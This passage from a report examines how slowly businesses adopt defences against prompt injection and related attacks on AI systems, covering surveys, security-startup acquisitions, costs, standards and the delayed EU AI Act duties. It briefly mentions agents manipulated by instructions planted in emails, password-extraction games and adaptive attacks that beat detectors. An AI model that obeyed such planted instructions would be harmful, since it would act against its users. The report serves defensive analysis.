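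Survey estimates of how often attacks happen also differ. In spring 2025, the research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) asked 302 security leaders about the previous 12 months, and 32% reported a prompt-based attack on an AI application. In Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025), only 15% of respondents reported a security incident involving generative AI, although Lakera sells protection against such incidents and has an interest in a high number. Failed attacks may not count as incidents, which could explain part of the gap. Neither figure is comparable with the 3.6% that Grosse and colleagues found, because they read each description and excluded those that didn't involve an attack on machine learning.

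### What counts as a security practice

These surveys asked about "practices" or a "process", so a company could truthfully answer yes because it has a policy telling staff not to paste customer records into a chatbot. None of them asked whether a company filters its model's inputs, limits what its agents can do or tests them with adaptive attacks.

In the 2024 survey, DSIT asked the 150 businesses that had or intended to have AI security practices to describe them. The most common answer, from 27%, was firewalls for AI, and 19% mentioned not sharing personal data with third parties. Another 29% of respondents didn't know what the practices were or would be, although they had been put forward as the right person to ask about cyber security.

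The surveys can also miss defences that a company has without knowing it. A small firm that pays for ChatGPT gets any resistance to injections that OpenAI has trained into the model and any filters OpenAI runs around it. The owner might still answer, correctly, that the firm has no security practices for AI. Businesses that bought finished AI products were less likely than average to have such practices (31%, compared with 40% of all businesses using AI), perhaps because they expected the supplier to handle security.

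The supplier can't do everything, however. OpenAI can train a model to distrust instructions in an email, but only the company using the model can decide whether its assistant needs permission to send invoices to strangers.

### From startups to general security companies

Many companies will first encounter these defences as a feature of a security product they already own. Larger security companies acquired several of these products by buying the specialist startups that developed them.

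The startups mostly sell filters and automated red-teaming, in which a program attacks the customer's model and reports what worked. Lakera, from Zurich, is known for its filter and for Gandalf, a public game in which players try to trick a model into revealing a password. Protect AI also scans downloaded model files for hidden malicious code. Robust Intelligence, co-founded by a Harvard professor, sold both testing and a filter, as did CalypsoAI. Mindgard, a 2022 spinout from Lancaster University, specialises in red-teaming.

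| Startup | Founded | Buyer | Deal announced | Approximate years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalypsoAI | 2018 | F5 | September 2025 | 7 |
| Robust Intelligence | 2019 | Cisco | August 2024 | 5 |
| Lakera | 2021 | Check Point | September 2025 | 4 |
| Protect AI | 2022 | Palo Alto Networks | April 2025 | 3 |

All four buyers already sold network or application security to many businesses. In January 2025, about five months after the Robust Intelligence deal, Cisco announced AI Defense, a product built partly on the startup's technology. The last step, moving a specialist's product into a general security catalogue, can therefore be quick.

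The three to seven years between a startup's founding and its acquisition are a poor measure of how long a defence takes to spread. CalypsoAI and Robust Intelligence started before ChatGPT existed, when their customers mainly used classifiers. Much of what their acquirers wanted in 2024 and 2025 was therefore newer than the companies. The table also leaves out startups that failed or were never acquired. An acquisition shows only that a product is available, not how many customers use it.

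Palo Alto Networks' deal with Protect AI isn't evidence that the startup's product works. It was announced six months before Nasr and colleagues reported that their adaptive search usually beat Protect AI's freely available detector. The products Palo Alto Networks sells may use better detectors, but the deal made the startup's methods available to many more companies before outsiders had tested them properly.

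The number of smaller sellers is growing too. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) reports counts of 66 AI security providers in the UK in 2025 and 111 a year later. Of the 50 that answered a survey, 32% had fewer than ten employees. The service they mentioned most was penetration testing, in which a specialist tries to break into a customer's system. For AI, this often includes attacks on the model's behaviour.

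### What holds companies back

Sellers told DSIT that clients who show little interest in AI security often have other priorities, underestimate the chance or impact of a breach, or think their existing security is enough. This is the sellers' view of people who declined to buy from them, but businesses themselves gave similar reasons in 2024. Among those without AI security practices, 14% hadn't considered it or didn't know enough about it, and another 14% said they didn't use AI for anything sensitive. The second reason is a good one if it's true, because a shop that uses a chatbot to polish its advertisements faces little risk from a planted instruction.

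Price is harder to judge. Providers estimated that 35% of AI security services cost the customer nothing, while 37% cost at least £50,000 a year. For ordinary software security, only 7% of services cost that much, and 39% cost less than £5,000. DSIT concludes that cost is less likely to be a significant barrier for smaller organisations because prices vary so widely. That seems too optimistic. Some providers said their services were still proofs of concept, so some of the free services may be trials that customers will later have to pay for. The survey also didn't ask buyers what they could afford.

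Filters also slow responses and create work for staff. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that checking outputs and detecting attacks add delay, while a conversational agent may have to reply within a second. If an email assistant handles 10,000 messages a day and its filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, somebody has to look at 100 harmless messages every day or let them go missing. Security teams already have too many alerts. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Threats and Alert Fatigue Challenge Cybersecurity Teams* reports on a survey of 168 security professionals by Filigran, which sells software for managing threats. When asked what wastes the most time, respondents most often chose false and low-priority alerts (26%). The question was about security work in general, not AI filters.

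A company might accept those costs if it knew how much protection it would get. But DSIT found that many providers assess AI systems with their own frameworks and internal tools, and that they agree on methods much less than in software security. Two providers could test the same email assistant with attacks of very different strength and both report that it passed. DSIT also found that no more than a handful of providers offered the same service for protecting AI systems after release.

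Many companies also have nobody who could question the result. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 82% of participants knew about machine learning, but only 29% knew about attacks on it. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites earlier interviews in which practitioners had little awareness of security because their employers put functionality first. The smallest companies are worse off. Among UK businesses with fewer than ten employees, the person most responsible for cyber security had a specialist IT job in only 3% of cases. Such a business can't be expected to write a policy for each of its agent's tools, as FIDES requires.

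These businesses rely on their suppliers, often without checking them. In the 2025/2026 survey, 38% of businesses said security was not a major concern when they bought software because they chose established companies, and only 15% formally reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. In 2020, one organisation told Kumar and colleagues that it used machine learning as a service and expected the provider to make it robust. Other security specialists assumed that free toolkits such as TensorFlow already resisted attacks because large companies had released them.

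Buyers also put little pressure on suppliers to improve security. When DSIT asked businesses in 2024 whether they expected any particular security features in AI products, 39% said no and 33% were unsure. Only 11% mentioned data protection and privacy, and 2% mentioned protection against hacking.

Insurers could apply some of that pressure, as they already do in ordinary cyber security. The UK government backs a certificate called Cyber Essentials for organisations with basic controls such as firewalls and regular updates. One charity told DSIT that insurance without it would be "prohibitively expensive". About 47% of UK businesses have some insurance against cyber attacks, usually as part of a wider policy, so similar conditions for AI could reach a lot of companies. Some AI security providers suggested that such conditions would increase demand. But insurers would need a reliable way to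 recognise a well-defended agent before they could charge less to cover it, and they would face the same lack of agreed tests.

### Voluntary standards and guidance

In 2025 the UK government published a voluntary code of practice for AI security. Its 13 principles cover a system's whole life, from design to disposal. Under the code, a company should assess threats to its AI system, test it, keep it updated and dispose of data and models properly. ETSI, a European standards body, used the code as a basis for its standard EN 304 223.

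Both documents describe a process but set no limit on how often attacks may succeed, so a company can follow every principle and still have an agent that acts on instructions in a stranger's email. The omission is understandable, because a fixed limit would mean little until testers agreed on which attacks to use. The process can still help, since a company that lists what its assistant can access may notice that the assistant doesn't need some of it, such as invoices.

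Among the AI security providers that DSIT surveyed, 92% knew of the code and 50% referred to it when creating or selling services. These companies sell help with this kind of work and are unusually well informed, so the figures are weak evidence about their customers. DSIT suggests that raising awareness, offering incentives or enforcing the rules among technology producers and buyers would increase uptake.

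The US standards agency, NIST, offers two main documents. Its AI Risk Management Framework, from 2023, sets out how an organisation should identify, measure and manage risks from AI. A separate NIST report, updated in 2025, classifies attacks on AI systems and describes the known defences and their limits. Neither is compulsory for private companies, and neither requires a defence to pass a particular test. The OWASP list that ranks prompt injection first is even less formal. It gives developers risks to consider and ways to reduce them, but OWASP doesn't certify that anyone has done so.

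ISACA's *A third of European organisations don't know if they have been hit* reports a survey of 681 European professionals in February 2026. The survey found that 26% of organisations didn't yet follow any framework for AI, and that most couldn't say how quickly they could halt an AI system in a crisis. ISACA is a professional association that sells AI training and qualifications.

### The EU's legal duty

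Article 15 of the EU's AI Act goes further than these documents because it concerns how a system performs. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. A written procedure alone would not satisfy this duty if the system were easy to manipulate. The developer must also take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidential data.

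The duty doesn't apply yet. Developers of many high-risk systems were due to comply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the deadline a few days before it arrived. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The law firm Cuatrecasas says in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the change covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 15.

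The European Commission explains in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* that the later dates will help ensure that technical standards and other tools are ready before the rules apply. Those standards matter for security because Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of protection, and somebody has to decide what that means for a model that attackers can break with enough attempts. If the standards only list steps for a developer to follow, the duty could in practice amount to completing those steps.

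Article 15 will also not cover many of the systems that ordinary companies use. The high-risk category includes areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and border control. Software that ranks job applicants is therefore covered, but a general email assistant usually isn't, even if it can read all the company's invoices. Article 15 mainly binds the developer of a high-risk system, while a company that uses one has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and monitoring how it works.

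Of the providers in DSIT's survey, 51% said legislation would encourage them to offer more AI security services, while 71% said demand from clients would.

### Years to wide adoption

Nobody can yet calculate how many years wide adoption will take, because no large survey has counted the companies that use any particular defence. Based on the British figures, the share of businesses with AI security practices would rise from 24% to 62% by the end of 2026 if every business that planned to introduce them within 12 months did so. DSIT could check this by repeating the question. But plans often slip, and more small businesses will take up AI, so the percentage could stay low even while the number of protected companies grows.

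Defences that a developer builds into a model, such as the instruction hierarchy, could spread almost as fast as companies move to new models, but those that each company has to set up for itself are likely to take much longer. Two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, is simpler than labelling an agent's tools, and few security specialists doubt its value. Google offered it free to all its users in 2011, but at the end of 2025 only 47% of UK businesses required it for any of their networks or applications, up from 40% a year earlier. Among large businesses, 90% did.
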